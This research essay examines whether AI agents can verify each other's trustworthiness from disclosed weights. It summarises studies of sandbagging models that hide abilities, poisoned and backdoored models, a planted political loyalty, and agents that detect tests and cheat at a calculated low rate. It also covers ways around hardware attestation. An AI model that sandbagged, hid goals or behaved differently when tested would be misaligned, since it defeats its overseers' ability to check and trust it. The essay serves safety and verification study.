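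The auditors' expectations misled them about a model called Yew. It was a copy of a small model that they already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. Because these layers made Yew bigger, the auditors expected it to be more capable. When it repeated commands that had already failed, they took this as a sign of deceit.

### What worked against sandbagging

Reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly misled the auditors. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, so its transcripts contained no evidence against it. Unusual prompts, including Bible verses, raised the scores of some honest models as much as those of the cheating models.

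Linear probes for deception did better. The auditors fitted them to a model's activations as it made statements in the role of an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar scored clearly high on many tests, and more consistently so than any other model. But the probes also responded to double negatives, which made Baobab, an honest model, look suspicious, and they didn't work at all on Oak. The auditors couldn't tell whether the probes were detecting deception, so they gave them little weight and cleared Cedar. This is another case of auditors failing to use good evidence, and these auditors were human experts.

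The most effective method was to train a copy of the model on a single correct answer. A model that lacks an ability shouldn't gain much from one example, while a model that is hiding the ability may start using it. In the second round, this training raised Cedar's scores sharply, which is how the auditors caught it. They ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking exercises, where the researchers later found it would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points. False alarms remained a problem, because honest Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test.

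This use of the weights helps a verifier but not an adversary, and it requires neither reading activations nor clever prompting. It probably works less well for goals than for abilities. One example can't teach a model advanced hacking, so a sudden jump in skill is evidence that the model already had the ability. But one example of keeping a promise might well teach both an honest agent and a treacherous one to keep promises in similar situations, and the two copies would then look alike.

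After the game, the researchers tried other methods on the models, this time knowing which ones were sandbagging. Adding random noise to the weights raised scores on tasks where a model was sandbagging only slightly more than on tasks where it wasn't. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found suspicious features in both sandbagging models, relating to errors, hedging and refusal. But the most active feature in the ordinary model from which both were derived was about refusing unethical requests, even though that model hadn't refused anything, so an auditor would probably have accused it of sandbagging too.

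### Biased doctors and poisoned tasks

Two studies from 2026 compared audits with and without internal access on other kinds of planted behaviour. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave medical biases to a language model with 8 billion weights. Depending on the version, the model leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, more aggressive treatment for young patients or lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 versions. It started with ten answers affected by the bias and had 15 turns to investigate, but each use of an internal tool took two turns. A judge scored its final description from 1 to 5.

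Internal access helped with some biases but not others. All three internal tools raised the score for the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered it by 0.21 for the age bias. Prompting alone worked best on models that mentioned the patient's sex, age or race when explaining their reasoning. The correlation between how often a model mentioned these and the auditor's score was 0.79. Prompting would lose this advantage with a model that keeps its reasons out of its explanations.

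*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for a more limited kind of fault. An attacker slips a few bad examples into a model's training data so that the model keeps inserting something the attacker chose, such as the word "Guatemala", when it does one particular task, such as writing a short verse. The auditor doesn't know the task or the inserted content, but does have the *base model*, which is the network before its last round of training. For each of 141 candidate tasks, the auditor measures how much the two models' next-word predictions differ. The auditor then takes the three tasks with the largest differences and searches the newer model's answers for words that recur and that the base model never uses.

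The first step needs only the probabilities that the models give to each possible next word. It ranked the poisoned task among the top three for 73 of 108 models. Comparing hidden states, the activations that pass from layer to layer, did so for only 25, and comparing the outputs of the last attention layer did so for 29. These internal comparisons used fewer prompts, but with the same prompts, the first step still ranked the poisoned task in the top three for 66 models.

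The internal comparisons did find all 108 when the auditor also had several clean models that had been through similar training. The activations were very informative, but only when the auditor could see how normal training changes them. An agent that discloses its weights to a rival may have no such models, or may not want to disclose them too. Better localisation would have added little, because the auditor often chose the right task but failed to recognise the planted content. With the default shortlist of three, perfect localisation could have added at most eight correct verdicts to the complete method's 56.

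### A loyalty that black-box audits missed

Lamerton and Roger planted something more like a treacherous goal. Their models behave normally unless a user expresses extreme views that would benefit one particular politician if acted on, in which case they encourage the user to act. They did so in about 70% of test conversations with this trigger, but in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without it, and almost never for a different politician.

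The researchers tried five prompting methods, including prefilling and sampling the user's side of the conversation. With each method, they collected 30 responses per model at each level of the auditor's prior knowledge. They found nothing, even when the auditor knew what kind of situation triggered the behaviour. But when the auditor knew which politician the models favoured, success on the fully trained models ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the method and the model.

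Even an auditor who knew both the politician and the trigger had trouble telling loyal models from ordinary ones. Automated audits drew out loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of runs on the three main models, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of runs before it had any loyalty training. By contrast, a language model that screened the training data could pick out poisoned examples even when they were a small fraction of the data, though its precision fell as that fraction shrank.

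Lamerton and Roger's results show that prompting, which performed best in AuditBench, can fail almost completely when a behaviour has a narrow trigger. They didn't test any method that uses activations, so their results don't show whether internal access would have exposed the loyalty.

### From finding a behaviour to trusting an agent

In the earlier illustration, B could accept the deal if its check cleared no more than about 16% of untrustworthy agents. The best AuditBench tool found the planted behaviour in 58% of runs. The auditing agent knew that every target had something to hide and never had to decide whether to trust one, so the other 42% is not a false pass rate and can't be compared with the 16%. The agent also had ten guesses. If B rejected A whenever one of ten guesses sounded bad, it would rarely be fooled, but it would hardly ever make a deal.

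Sun and colleagues come closer to measuring what B needs, because they also audited clean models. Their method cleared 29 of the 30 clean models and at most eight (15%) of the 53 poisoned models in which the attack had worked well. A clean model was therefore about 6.4 times as likely to pass as one of those poisoned models. B needed a ratio of at least six, so a check with these rates would narrowly justify the deal.

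Those rates depend on conditions that a treacherous negotiator could avoid. Sun and colleagues count an attack as working well when the planted content appears in at least 60% of the model's answers on the poisoned task, while an agent planning a single betrayal would misbehave much less often. Across all 108 poisoned models, including those with weak attacks, the method wrongly cleared 51. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list of 141 candidates, it wrongly cleared 100. One attack escaped the search for repeated words by rotating through five different names for the same thing. The researchers were testing for a known type of fault in a known list of places, but B knows neither the type of fault nor the places to check when it examines A.

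AuditBench has too few behaviours to show that a tool meets B's limit of a 16% false pass rate, even if the tool catches every one. Its 56 models contain only 14 different behaviours, and running the same tool 16 times on each model doesn't add new ones. If B treats each behaviour as one trial, catching all 14 would make B 95% confident only that the tool's false pass rate is below about 19%.

It is also hard to know whether planted behaviours resemble goals that arise by themselves during training. Planted behaviours may be easier to find, since narrow training can leave the kind of trace that misled Cywiński and colleagues in their first draft. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same worry about their own models. But planted behaviours may also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues note that their cheating models never had to work out when to cheat. A model that has to work this out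 may do so in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it, though it might also adapt to resist the audit. Wang and colleagues found that the training recipe also affects what the tools reveal. Among models with a racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy showed more of the bias in their activations. Among models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of their general conversational ability showed less. So B can't simply adjust for the artificiality of the test, because it could make hidden goals either easier or harder to find.

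B's harder problem is not knowing which of the test models A resembles. Suppose B counts every AuditBench run that fails to name the behaviour as a false pass. Scaffolded text completion would then be within B's limit on models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, missing 13% of them. On models that learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, the average tool would miss 78%. If A has a hidden goal that arose in ordinary training, these figures may not apply to it.

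## Can a verifier learn enough by running the network?

B could watch what A does instead of trying to read its goal. Anyone who holds the weights can put a copy of A in any situation they can describe, as often as they like, without A's owner finding out. They can reset the copy, change one detail and run it again. They can also retrain copies, as Taylor and colleagues did to catch a model that was hiding its abilities. Most of this requires no interpretability, so it is the strongest reply to the claim that weights are useless to a verifier who can't read them. The Go attackers beat KataGo without understanding it, and a verifier might learn to trust an agent in the same way.

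### Two programs that simulate each other

In the trust game, Alice simulated Bobble's AI, but the AI didn't simulate her. When two agents make a deal, though, each may want to see the other's choice before making its own. The obvious program runs the opponent and copies its choice. If both agents use it, A runs B, which runs A, which runs B, and so on, and neither program ever returns a choice.

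*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixed this with a little randomness. With a small probability ε, its program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose players A and B both use this program with ε set at 0.05. A has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately. If it doesn't, it runs B, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately, and so on. The chain is certain to end, because every step has the same chance of ending it. It takes (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 19 here, and the chance of needing more than 100 is about 0.6%. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program before it copies the move of the one it ran, so both players always cooperate.

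A player can't gain by defecting against this program. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, a player that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time and averages 1.1, compared with 2 for cooperating. Occasional defection doesn't help either. Each defection gains the player 1, but the program copies it 95% of the time, and losing the program's cooperation lowers the player's payoff by 2, for an average loss of 1.9. Two copies of the program are therefore in equilibrium, and this holds for any ε up to a half. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

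For large neural networks, Cooper and colleagues prefer this approach to proofs, because the program only has to run its opponent, not analyze it. The opponent's code doesn't have to match the program's own either. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld explains that his program also cooperates with one that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". That proof is easy because Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent.

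Like FairBot, the program cooperates with opponents that cooperate with everybody. Filan found this sad, since the program could have exploited them. Oesterheld was less sure, because a player might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and others that punish anyone who exploits it.

The problem is bigger with three players, because if each program simulates both of the others, every run starts almost two more on average. With ε at 0.05, the process finishes only about 5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw the length of the chain, then control the random numbers its simulations receive so that their chains are shorter. The programs also store results to avoid repeating work. If all the players can see the same random numbers, this method supports any deal that leaves each player better off than the others could force that player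 to be. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs of this kind cannot support every such deal.

### How many runs are enough?

A single simulation may not be enough to deter cheating. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a sender can keep $3 or pass it on. Money passed on doubles to $6, and the recipient either returns $4 or keeps everything. If the sender runs the recipient's program once and passes on the money only if that run is fair, the recipient does best by keeping everything a quarter of the time. This earns it $2.25 on average, compared with $2 for always being fair. If the sender runs the program twice and requires both runs to be fair, the recipient does best by never cheating.

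More runs also tell B more about an agent that isn't adjusting its behaviour to the test. Suppose A would cheat in a share r of situations. The probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that B can't rule out with 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, B can be 95% confident that A cheats in fewer than 0.3% of situations. After a million clean runs, A could still be cheating in up to 3 situations in a million, at the same confidence level.

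In the earlier illustration, B could accept about a 10% chance of being cheated, and 29 clean runs of the deal would rule out a higher rate. A longer relationship requires more runs. If A will make 10,000 decisions and B wants less than a 5% chance of even one betrayal, the betrayal rate has to be below 5 in a million, and it takes about 600,000 clean runs to show that. With the weights, those runs require only computing time.

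The weights also make some runs unnecessary. If the network gives its decision in a single word, such as "accept" or "refuse", one run gives the exact probability of each word. B needs repeated sampling only to cover different situations, or long sequences of actions that it can't work through one by one.

The weights also give B more control over each run. Prefilling, user sampling and text completion all need more than a chat window. For user sampling, Sheshadri and colleagues had to insert the marker that opens a user's turn, and for text completion they had to remove the conversation format. An owner can block all three methods at the interface, but not on a copy that someone else holds.

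The 3/n bound depends on how varied the runs are. A thousand slightly reworded versions of one offer are closer to one test than to a thousand. The bound also counts only the failures that B notices. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can also "pretend", meaning that it serves its own ends in a way that looks like compliance. Such an agent never needs to comply, and more testing won't expose it.

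### An agent that expects to be tested

The bound treats A's rate of cheating as fixed, but A might choose it with the tests in mind. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, rejects it if it fails any, and otherwise uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant always cheated 1% of the time, passing every test would reduce that chance to below 1 in 20,000.

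A strategic assistant would cheat less often. If it can't distinguish tests from real use, it has to choose one probability of cheating, p, for both. If it values only successful cheating, it maximises the chance of passing times the amount of cheating afterwards:

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

The best choice is p = 1/1,001, or about one decision in a thousand. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it does, it cheats about ten times in 10,000 uses.

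A false pass rate of 37% is well above the 16% that B could accept in the illustration. But the illustration assumed that an untrustworthy agent would certainly cheat once it had the deal, whereas this one would cheat in only about one deal in a thousand. The tests mostly work by making frequent cheating too risky.

The result is even better for B if A also gains from honest dealing. According to the paper's formula, A's best choice is never to cheat if an honest use is worth at least 1/1,001 as much to it as a dishonest one. Most deals worth making would meet that condition. The conclusion assumes that B notices every failure and that A cannot tell a test from a real use.

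### What if the agent recognises the test?

If A always knows when B is testing it, A can behave perfectly in every test and cheat afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions.

Current language models can often spot a test, though far from always. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real transcript, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 0.83 on a different collection, and up to 0.95 when the transcripts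 showed a model carrying out tasks rather than chatting. A negotiating agent's work would be more like those tasks.

These scores are somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most realistic, so models may partly be reacting to writing style. The study also asked the models directly, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted.

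Some models mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's tests, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% for the later Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. The tests differed, so these figures don't show that the problem is shrinking, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The same paper describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

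Recognising a test also affects a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or removing the directions in a model's activations associated with recognising tests changed its behaviour on safety tests.

This is a serious objection, but a score of 0.89 is much less useful to a cheat than it sounds. Suppose A cheats only when it is confident that a situation is real, and it mistakes one test in a hundred for reality. Its chance of getting through 1,000 tests without being caught is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Even if it mistook only one test in a thousand, its chance would be about 37%. A's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether some real situations are unmistakable.

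B also has an advantage over most testers because, as the other party to the deal, it will write many of the messages A receives. It can use the same messages in private runs and in the real negotiation. Oesterheld's program depends on this. Cooper and colleagues note that a simulated program can't tell how many layers of simulation lie above it, so it can't tell whether it is in a simulation. But B's advantage covers only the inputs it controls, so if A can check the news, its bank balance or a message from its owner, B has to fake those too.

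With the weights, B can also try to stop A from recognising tests. Li and colleagues describe work in which linear probes detected test recognition in the activations of a 70-billion-weight model. B could remove the direction that such a probe finds and see whether A behaves worse. This takes some interpretability, but B needs to find only one fairly common concept, and it can get labelled examples by showing A tests and real conversations. As with honesty steering in AuditBench, the intervention may produce false signs of guilt.

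Another option is to retrain a copy until it ignores the signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tried this on open-weight models with three kinds of planted fault, which included agreeing with certain users about science and writing insecure code after a trigger. The training penalised a model if a probe on one of its internal layers could detect which setting it was in. This reduced the faults without a measurable loss of performance. But the insecure-code fault faded even though the probe could still detect the setting, and in some runs the faults disappeared and then returned as the penalty increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes test-dependent behaviour harder but can't guarantee that it is gone.

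Another drawback for B is that retraining tends to remove the bad behaviour, so B learns little about the original if the retrained copy is clean. B would have to insist on dealing with that copy instead, and A's owner would have to accept an agent that B had modified.

### What if the trigger never comes up?

A could also wait for something that never happens in a test. Suppose 5% of real decisions contain a sign that B can't reproduce, and A cheats only when it sees that sign. After A passes a million tests, the 3/n bound puts its rate of cheating below 3 in a million, but the true rate is 5%. The bound holds only for situations like the ones B tested, and none of those contained the sign. Kovařík and colleagues show that when such signs are common enough in real use, waiting for one can be the agent's best plan, and more tests then don't improve the chance of catching it.

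B can reproduce some triggers easily. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, then rejected them after a firmware update that HP had programmed to take effect only months later. Someone with a copy of an agent that waits for a date like this can tell it that it is next year. B can also test rare but dangerous situations far more often than they occur, such as when B is about to go bankrupt or A could take everything at once. But B has to think of the situation first, and Lamerton and Roger's prompting methods found nothing even when the auditor knew what kind of situation mattered.

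*Gradient search* lets B look for a trigger without guessing what it is. B chooses an outcome it fears, such as A taking the payment and delivering nothing, and searches for inputs that make it more likely, just as an attacker would. B doesn't have to wait for A to cheat, because it can read the output probabilities directly. B can then see when a change to the input raises the probability of cheating from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, which ordinary sampling would almost certainly miss.

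How well a search works depends on how the trigger is built. Suppose A cheats when a message contains a certain ten-digit code. There are ten billion codes, so a million random ones have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right one. If each correct digit makes cheating slightly more likely, B can find the digits one at a time in at most 100 tries. If only the complete code has any effect, the search does no better than guessing. Search worked well on the small networks in the 2026 verification competition, but it is harder on text.

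A successful search may not reveal A's goal either. Trustworthy agents also fail on some inputs, so B can probably find a string of nonsense that makes an honest A give its money away or break a promise. Cheating whenever a partner seems about to go bankrupt looks like a goal, but cheating after forty random characters might come from a planted trigger or an ordinary weakness. B can limit the search to realistic messages, but it may then miss a planted trigger that looks like nonsense. Whatever the cause, a hostile B can use any input that makes A misbehave, while an honest B might respond to finding one by walking away from the deal.

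A safer approach is to limit what A can receive once the deal begins. Kovařík and colleagues suggest restricting an AI's real inputs to match its tests. Suppose A and B agree that A will see only a form with 10,000 possible entries, and that A will start afresh each time. B can run every entry and read the probability of each answer, so it doesn't need a statistical bound. Any trigger would show up in the tests, because A never receives anything else. The limit also gives A some protection, because a hostile B can't send it a strange message. This could work for a trade or a treaty with a few clearly defined moves, but not for the kind of merger Dai proposed, where B needs to know what A would want in situations nobody has listed.

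## What can weights not settle, however well they are read?

Even if B could read A's goal from the disclosed weights without error, to rely on its deal with A it would still need to know whether A really runs those weights, what else steers A, and whether A will be the same next month.

### Is this the network that A runs?

Several commenters on the debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky thought the main obstacle was proving that an AI runs the weights it discloses. One imagined an AI that claims to be GPT-5 and recites one of GPT-5's weights as proof. A correct answer would show only that the AI has access to GPT-5's file. The same commenter pointed out that rebel AIs on their own hardware would have strong reasons to lie and no neutral party to expose them. A defender of program equilibrium replied, fairly, that the theory only describes what follows once the players are bound by the programs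 they submit, but two real agents have to find a way to bind themselves.

In the earlier illustration, B is 60% confident in A and needs 90%. Suppose B now reads the weights perfectly, so its false pass rate on genuine files is zero. If every untrustworthy agent can show a clean file and run a different one, untrustworthy agents pass as often as trustworthy ones, and B's confidence stays at 60%. B needs trustworthy agents to pass at least six times as often as untrustworthy ones, so it can accept the deal only if at most one untrustworthy agent in six can get away with a fake.

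Fakes also make disclosure a poor signal of honesty, because an untrustworthy A that shows a file it never runs risks much less than a trustworthy A that shows its real weights. In the illustration, the trustworthy A's expected loss from an attack is 3.

B can catch some fakes by running the file on the messages A receives and comparing the replies. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that this check works when the verifier has the weights, everything the network was given to read and the random seed. Small rounding differences between machines can still change a word. The larger problem is that A can run the disclosed network faithfully until the day it betrays B. B can refuse to act on a message until the check is finished, but will find out too late if the betrayal is that A takes the money.

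### Hardware that reports what it loaded

One proposed answer is *remote attestation*. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a processor. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, which can include a check on the weight file, and signs the fingerprint with the key. B verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

The protected mode that attestation relies on slows a system only slightly when the software is configured well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with and without it. For a model with 229 billion weights, the slowdown was about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight. With badly configured software, it was 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid both work for a confidential computing company, and they measured only speed, assuming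 the protection was secure.

According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the design protects against the software that manages the machine but assumes that whoever physically holds the machine can be trusted. That suits a customer renting from a large cloud company, but a rival agent's owner may keep the machine in its own building, where the security is weakest.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and its memory and drops chosen writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel's system, they used this to forge the report that a remote party relies on. The board costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and Intel and AMD replied that their designs don't cover attackers with physical access. According to the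 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers gave up some physical resistance to keep the overhead low.

An owner may not even need to tamper with the hardware. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a particular connection. None stopped an attack in which the client checks a genuine machine but ends up talking to another one.

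One commenter suggested a test that doesn't need the manufacturer's key. B would write a program that takes ten seconds on a known chip but twenty in the fastest simulation of that chip. If A returns the right answer in about ten seconds, the program probably ran directly on the chip. The commenter acknowledged that this fails if A has secretly built special chips or a faster simulator, and a rich and capable rival might have done either.

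A and B could instead let a third party they both trust control the machine. That would probably work, but another commenter observed that a party able to vouch for what every computer is running already provides a powerful way to coordinate. Such a party could hold both sides' deposits and enforce many deals without anyone disclosing weights.

### Proving where a reply came from

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how cryptography can remove the need to trust the machine. The owner first publishes a *commitment*, a short code computed from the whole network that in practice ties the owner to those weights. For each reply, the owner produces a proof that the committed network generated it. Faking a proof would require breaking the cryptography, no matter who owns the hardware.

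Anthropic and its partners tested their prototype, FlashProve, on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip. Checking a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves replies from smaller models, with about 32 billion weights, but covers more of each reply.

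| Method | Network | Reported cost | What B learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation, measured by Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion weights | 1.5% to 3% slower | Which software the machine loaded |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic | 400 billion weights | 72 to 94 times ordinary running, per chip | By default, that one token is the network's top choice |
| Sable, from Solberg | 32 billion weights | 41 to 50 times ordinary running | That every token of a reply is right, including random choices |

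The last two figures come from different comparisons, so they can't be used to rank the two systems. The description of FlashProve's default comes from Solberg, who adds that an optional mode checks every token by a looser standard. Solberg also notes that a reply someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

Proofs already cost little enough for valuable deals. Sable takes 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents' worth of computing to prove 4,096 tokens. Proving 10,000 replies of that length would cost about $640 and take one chip eleven days.

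Sable requires A to run a slightly different network. Ordinary networks use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary with how the machine groups its work, so Sable replaces it with exact whole-number arithmetic. On a standard collection of text, the top choice of the whole-number version matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions, so B would have to inspect the version that A will run. Because that version gives the same answer every time, a B who holds the weights and can see the prompt and the random seed can also rerun it and compare the answers, with a small fraction of the computation a proof needs.

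Faster proofs check less of a model's computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a network's calculations in about 6 milliseconds and then opens only selected activations, whereas the older zkLLM system takes 388 seconds to prove a full run of a model with 7 billion weights. Song also checks a random sample. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Sampling is reasonable against a company that serves a cheaper model to save money, because the company has to cheat on a large scale, but it is no use against an agent that only needs to change "refuse" to "accept".

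Even a complete proof covers only the reply. Song explains that such a proof shows that the owner has a valid record of the calculation, but doesn't show what any particular chip was doing. A's owner could let the disclosed network write every message to B while a different network moves the money.

### One set of weights, two ends

The network is also only one part of an agent. Suppose A controls the water in a reservoir that it shares with B, whose fields flood when the level goes above 10 metres. A's network takes two numbers, the target t from its owner's instructions and the current level x, and computes

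output = t − x

A lets water in when the output is positive and drains it when the output is negative. The weights are 1, −1 and 0, and B can read them perfectly. If the instructions set the target t at 5, A keeps the reservoir at 5 metres, as the two sides agreed. If they set t at 12, the output at 5 metres is 7, and A keeps filling until B's fields are under water. The weights are the same in both cases, so they don't show which target the owner will choose.

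A language model's target is usually a paragraph of text, but the difficulty is the same. A perfect reading of the weights might show that the model does whatever its owner tells it to, and B would then have to ask about the owner. The reading would be more useful if it showed that the model refuses to cheat whatever its instructions are, because B could then reasonably concede more in a deal involving that model.

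Instructions are the easiest part to add to the disclosure. Song's design includes hidden instructions in the commitment, so a provider can't swap them without anyone noticing. But B also needs to read them, because proof that they haven't changed doesn't show they are harmless. An agent may also have a memory, which changes with every conversation, and other models may rewrite or block what it produces.

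Tools are a harder problem, because a dishonest owner can use them to turn an honest network against B. Suppose A's network keeps every promise unless its partner has already broken one. The owner, who controls the network's news feed, inserts a false report that B has broken the treaty, and the network retaliates as it would if the report were true. The weights are still the ones B inspected, the instructions are faultless, and a proof that the network produced this decision from this input would be valid. Song lists "the truth of external tool outputs" among what the system doesn't try to protect.

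### After the check

Even after a flawless inspection, an owner can also retrain an agent and could give it a new goal within days. This takes little work, judging by how easily researchers gave ordinary models hidden behaviours for the auditing games.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, when the system starts. B could ask for it again before every important step, since a full check of processor and graphics chip took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026). Proofs of inference are better at detecting later changes, because A can no longer produce a valid proof for the old commitment if its weights change, and B can require a proof with every message. But A can still stop sending proofs once it has what it wants.

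A ban on all changes would prevent an honest A from learning from experience or repairing flaws it discovers. If A and B allow updates, B has to inspect each new version or find a way to trust the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents proofs of training for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. Its proofs took between 16 and 131 seconds for a challenge of 512 tokens, excluding the time needed to commit to the weights. Such a proof could eventually show that an owner followed a stated procedure, but B would still have to judge whether the procedure and its training text could give A a new goal.

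### When the owner has prepared the file

So far, B has been able to read whatever file it holds. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can plant hidden behaviour that nobody can feasibly detect, even with the weights and the training data. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026), the main result covers simple classifiers in which only the final layer is trained, on top of fixed random features. A preliminary result covers ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody has shown the same for language models trained in the ordinary way.

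For the networks the theorem covers, no practical inspection can pass clean networks noticeably more often than tampered ones, and B needs a ratio of six. An honest owner therefore can't show that its network is clean. The theorem doesn't cover the agents that are likely to negotiate, which are far more complicated and are trained differently. For them, the stronger evidence is still the poor record of auditors against models trained not to confess. But the theorem does show that even a highly skilled person with the weights can't always find what the owner has hidden.

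### The adversary can try it and see

A hostile B doesn't need to settle any of this. It can use the file to develop an attack, then try the attack on the real agent. If the attack works, B has no reason to care whether the file was genuine or what A's instructions were.

In the illustration, 40% of agents are untrustworthy, so if half of those show fake files, 20% of all files are fake. A hostile B would then lose at most a fifth of what it expected to gain from the files, and less if the fakes resemble the real networks, since attacks often carry over between related weights. An honest B that read the files perfectly would be only 75% confident that an agent that passed was trustworthy, so it would refuse every deal.

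The gaps in what weights reveal also hinder an adversary. An attack that works on a bare copy may fail against an agent with private instructions, a filter on its messages or a tool that limits how much it can spend. Retraining may also remove the flaw. If B gets only one attempt, these uncertainties could deter it. An owner could also plant an obvious weakness in a decoy file and watch for anyone who tries to exploit it, but would then have to give up using that file to win trust.

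Closing the gaps would also remove much of this protection. To satisfy an honest B completely, A would have to prove that it runs the disclosed weights, reveal its instructions, memory and tools, and promise not to change. A hostile B could then practise on an exact copy of the whole agent, knowing that any attack it found would still work later.

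## Would better interpretability shift the balance?

Many of the failed audits relied on a small AI model that often had the right evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion from it. A stronger model might learn more from the same weights file, and by late 2026 a few models could literally read weights.

### Weights as plain text

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can identify what a small network does from its weights, printed as rows of numbers. Astra named the game that each of four networks plays (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway) without a list of candidates or a way to run the networks. The MIT group made only a few attempts at most tasks, and Kundu (2026) points out in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that the group stated no grading rules.

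Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London started repeating the work the next day. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave each of the four networks three times to Astra and three times to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each model named the game in all 12 of its runs. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, so they hadn't simply been guessing before.

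Most of this is visible in the first layer. Each network takes a ten-by-ten board as input, and every weight in its first layer corresponds to a known square and a known kind of object. If no obstacle ever appears on a square during training, the weights for an obstacle there are never adjusted and stay small. A plot of the large weights therefore shows where objects appeared during training, and a person can spot Breakout's paddle in it.

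Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games to see whether Astra could read more than this picture. In Whac-A-Mole, Astra identified the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. But it described the agent as scoring by stepping on a mole, when in this version the agent has to choose "do nothing" to whack it. In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a ship that shoots at it. Astra described the shots as moving hazards but never identified the ship as their source. The third game uses "up" and "down" to fire a gun, which Astra identified in one of three runs. For a negotiating agent, the equivalent would be learning that it tracks which accounts nobody audits, but not what it does when it finds one.

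The same researchers then tried something closer to B's job. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights each, one clean and one poisoned to write gibberish whenever it reads a certain keyword. Astra could open the files but couldn't run any code, and it had been told that one of the two was poisoned. It picked the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it was done in extra training at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 right 17% of the time, and Goworek and colleagues don't count the second result as good evidence of skill.

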